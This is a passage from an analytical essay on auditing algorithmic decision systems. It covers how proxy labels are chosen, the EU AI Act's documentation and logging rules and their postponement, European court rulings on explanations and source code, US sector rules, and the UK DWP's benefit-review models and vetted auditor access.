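Selbst and Barocas also imagine a lender that uses social media data. The data predict default, but nobody can say why, and the model rejects more Black applicants, who sue. If the law demanded an intuitive link, the engineer could only point to a statistical relationship, and the lender would lose. With records of the project, she might show that the team had tested the model with and without the social media data, and that including them had reduced the racial gap. Selbst and Barocas argue that a court should hear this evidence, but don't claim that it would settle the case.

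One of their proposals is an algorithmic impact statement, modelled on the reports that American agencies write before projects that affect the environment. Developers would describe their target variable, data and features, the options they rejected and why, and the predicted effects of each option, including doing nothing. A public version would be open to comment, and a regulator or court could see a private version when needed.

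This is a good way to disclose the history of a label, but Selbst and Barocas treat it as a complement to explanations of the model, and accept that some models will remain hard to judge. A statement about the health-need algorithm might have disclosed that its developers used cost to represent need, but it would not have revealed the gap in cost between equally sick Black and White patients, which somebody had to calculate from outcomes.

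Developers may also give better reasons afterwards than they had at the time. CarCorp's team never explicitly debated which definition of quality was fairer, so a statement written at the end could easily have described a debate that didn't happen. Emails and minutes from the project would be better evidence.

### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act comes close to requiring many of these records. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring, lending and deciding on public benefits.

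Article 11 requires the provider, usually the developer, to prepare technical documentation before putting a system on the market. An annex lists the contents, which include the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise for, and how the provider obtained and labelled the data. Article 10 also requires providers to set out their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. These duties directly cover the choice of label, although the Act doesn't expressly require providers to document the labels they rejected.

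The AI Act's definitions let providers set the purpose against which their system's performance is judged. The consolidated text, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales material and documentation, and "performance" as the system's ability to achieve that purpose. A company that says its tool predicts cost can therefore document excellent performance, even if hospitals buy the tool to find ill patients. However, the Act also requires providers to consider foreseeable misuse, which might cover this case.

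The documentation is for regulators rather than the public. Providers must keep it for ten years, and regulators can also obtain training data where they need it. But the Act doesn't expressly require providers to preserve a snapshot of that data, so the data may no longer exist when regulators request it.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Other articles require keeping the logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Six months would be too short for the comparisons in the hospital study. If a hospital scores a patient in January and deletes the log in August, it no longer has her score in December, when a full year of costs and diagnoses is available. An investigator could argue that the purpose of a yearly prediction calls for longer storage, but she would probably do so after the log was deleted.

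If an institution relies on a high-risk system for a decision that seriously affects a person, she can ask under Article 86 for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. She might learn that a risk score contributed to the refusal of her benefit, but the article doesn't entitle her to know why the designers trained the score on past fraud findings.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into products until 2 August 2028, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* explains. Investigators therefore can't yet rely on Articles 11 and 12. Whether they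 can rely on Article 86 is less clear, because it is in a different chapter from the postponed requirements but covers only high-risk systems.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also makes it easier to diagnose bias. The hospital study depended on knowing patients' race, and European data protection law restricts the use of such information. An exception lets organisations process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It previously covered only providers of high-risk systems, but the Omnibus extends it to the institutions that use those systems and to the providers and users of other AI systems. The Omnibus gives risk-scoring tools for public permits as an example of where bias could arise. The exception permits an institution to look for bias in its own system, but gives outsiders no access to the data.

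### What a person can demand: two European rulings

European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit inadequate. Dun & Bradstreet resisted explaining the assessment.

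The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The company might satisfy the duty by telling her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

That helps someone correct an error or contest a refusal, but it mostly concerns the logic of the individual decision. Suppose the company says that two more years at the same address would have got her the contract. She learns what raises her score, but not whether the score predicts missed payments, debt collection or something else, or how well that outcome represents her willingness to pay a phone bill. She could argue that the predicted outcome is one of the "principles" of the assessment, but the reasons for choosing it seem harder to obtain.

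The court also ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much she may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. The authority or court can therefore examine more than the person does, but only as far as her claim requires.

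In September 2025 the Spanish Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, access to the source code of BOSCO. Electricity companies use this government software to check which customers qualify for a discount on their bills. Civio asked to see the code after reports that BOSCO was turning away people who were entitled to the discount. Civio found that some recipients of widows' pensions were among those wrongly refused. The government withheld the code, citing intellectual property and security, and lower courts agreed, but the Supreme Court overturned their decisions.

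BOSCO applies eligibility rules set by law, so an investigator needs the code to check whether the program follows them. BOSCO was not trained on a proxy label, and its fault is the same type as the coding errors in Arkansas.

For a trained model, source code would help less. The training program would name the column that the model learned to predict, but it would not contain the reasons for choosing that column, the records in it or the outcomes of past decisions. A ruling that requires disclosure of only the code could therefore reveal that a program breaks the law without letting anyone test whether the column was a bad label.

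### Rules in the United States

American law gives people different kinds of access in different sectors. Under federal credit law, a lender that refuses someone credit must give the main specific reasons, such as too little time in their job. The applicant learns why they were refused, but not which label the lender's model was trained to predict.

An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office goes further for federal agencies, requiring those that use AI with a high impact on people's rights or safety to assess its purpose and whether the data suit that purpose. A serious assessment would cover the label. But agencies write these assessments themselves and can grant waivers, and the memorandum gives outsiders no new right to read the results.

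California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, including data used to develop or customise a system for them. An investigator with these files could compare scores with later performance, and might be able to retrain the model. The rules don't require the employer to record why it chose the label.

A lawsuit can uncover the label's history more directly. Selbst and Barocas note that the parties can demand documents and question developers under oath about what they chose and why. Litigation in Idaho revealed how the state had built its budget formula. But people need grounds for a lawsuit before they see the evidence. An April 2025 executive order also told federal agencies to give low priority to claims based on a system's unequal effects rather than on intent, which leaves more of these cases to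 private plaintiffs.

### Gaming, and the UK's welfare trial

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine learning model that helps choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, to review for errors and fraud. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that staff will still make every decision about a reviewed claim. The department says some of the model's criteria must remain confidential to protect the benefit system.

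The risk of gaming is a much stronger reason to withhold inputs and thresholds than to withhold the label. If a recent change of bank account raised a person's score, a fraudster who knew this would keep the old account. If the department announced that its model predicted overpayments found in past reviews, a fraudster would learn almost nothing about how to avoid selection, but an investigator would learn that the model might reflect whom staff had chosen to review. The reasons for choosing the label and the error rates for each group would be similarly hard to exploit.

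Disclosures about the department's earlier model suggest that some of this information can be released safely. Since about 2022, the department has used this model, called the Advances Model, to score requests for early payments. Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits* says the model was trained on past fraudulent claims, which identifies the label, at least in general terms. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request. The department has since published a fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

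Campaigners want much more disclosure. In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, Big Brother Watch accuses the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) of refusing to publish details of its algorithms that it is obliged to publish, and of giving people under review minimal explanation. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, expect millions of claimants to go through these reviews in the coming years.

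IBTimes UK also cites research by the Administrative Fairness Lab that only 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error. Many people therefore go through a review that finds nothing wrong, but judging how well claims are selected also requires the error rate among randomly chosen claims. If that rate were 18 per cent, selection would hardly be better than chance. If it were 7 per cent, selected claims would be three times as likely to contain an error. The department already reviews random samples of claims to estimate how much it overpays nationally. If those reviews use similar standards, and the department stores the score the model would have given each claim, it could make this comparison at little extra cost.

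### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Privacy is a more serious objection than gaming, because the most useful records combine a person's inputs, group and score with what later happened to them. Removing names doesn't always hide who someone is, since a rare illness and a postcode may identify them. An agency could keep full records for a random tenth of cases and delete the rest sooner. It could still compare groups, but most people could no longer have their own decision replayed.

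The records also describe staff. In a survey of 100 practitioners, Chappidi and colleagues found evidence that employees resist some record-keeping meant for accountability, and warn that such records can become a form of surveillance. This could make the records less reliable. If managers judge assessors by how often they override a score, assessors may override it less often, or give whatever reason is least likely to cause trouble.

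Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold the label than to withhold the model. Selbst and Barocas point out that a company can document its choices without disclosing the model, though it may not want competitors to read about its strategy and constraints.

Written reasons take more work to record than numerical inputs. An agency that makes a million decisions a year, each from 300 numerical inputs of eight bytes, needs about 2.4 gigabytes to store the inputs, which would fit on a cheap memory card. If staff override 50,000 of those decisions and spend two minutes explaining each, the explanations take about 1,670 hours, or roughly one employee's working year. The European Parliament and Council of the EU say that compliance with the AI Act became a heavier burden than expected because technical standards and national arrangements were late, which helps explain the delay to the high-risk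 rules.

### Access for vetted auditors

Opening the records to approved auditors rather than to everyone could address several of these objections. The EU's Digital Services Act already does something similar for the largest online platforms. Researchers can apply for access to the platforms' data if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure.

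For the UK trial, an auditor could use the department's computers to examine the label, the scores, the review findings and the random sample. She might publish that the model predicts past overpayments, and that among claimants with the same score, reviews found errors for 20 per cent of one group and 12 per cent of another. The public would learn that the score treats the groups differently, without fraudsters learning which inputs to change.

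An auditor would need some protection against altered files. When an institution stores a model version or a log, it can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, an idea that Kroll and others set out in 2017. The fingerprint is a short code that reveals practically nothing about the file but changes if anyone edits it. Years later, the auditor can recalculate the fingerprint and compare it with the published one to see whether she has the original. This check can't show whether the original log was truthful or complete.

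Auditors with vetted access must also be independent. If the department chooses the auditor, sets the questions and can block publication, outsiders have little more reason to trust the auditor's report than one by the department itself. An audit of groups does not replace an explanation to the person under review, who may be the only one able to spot an error in their file.
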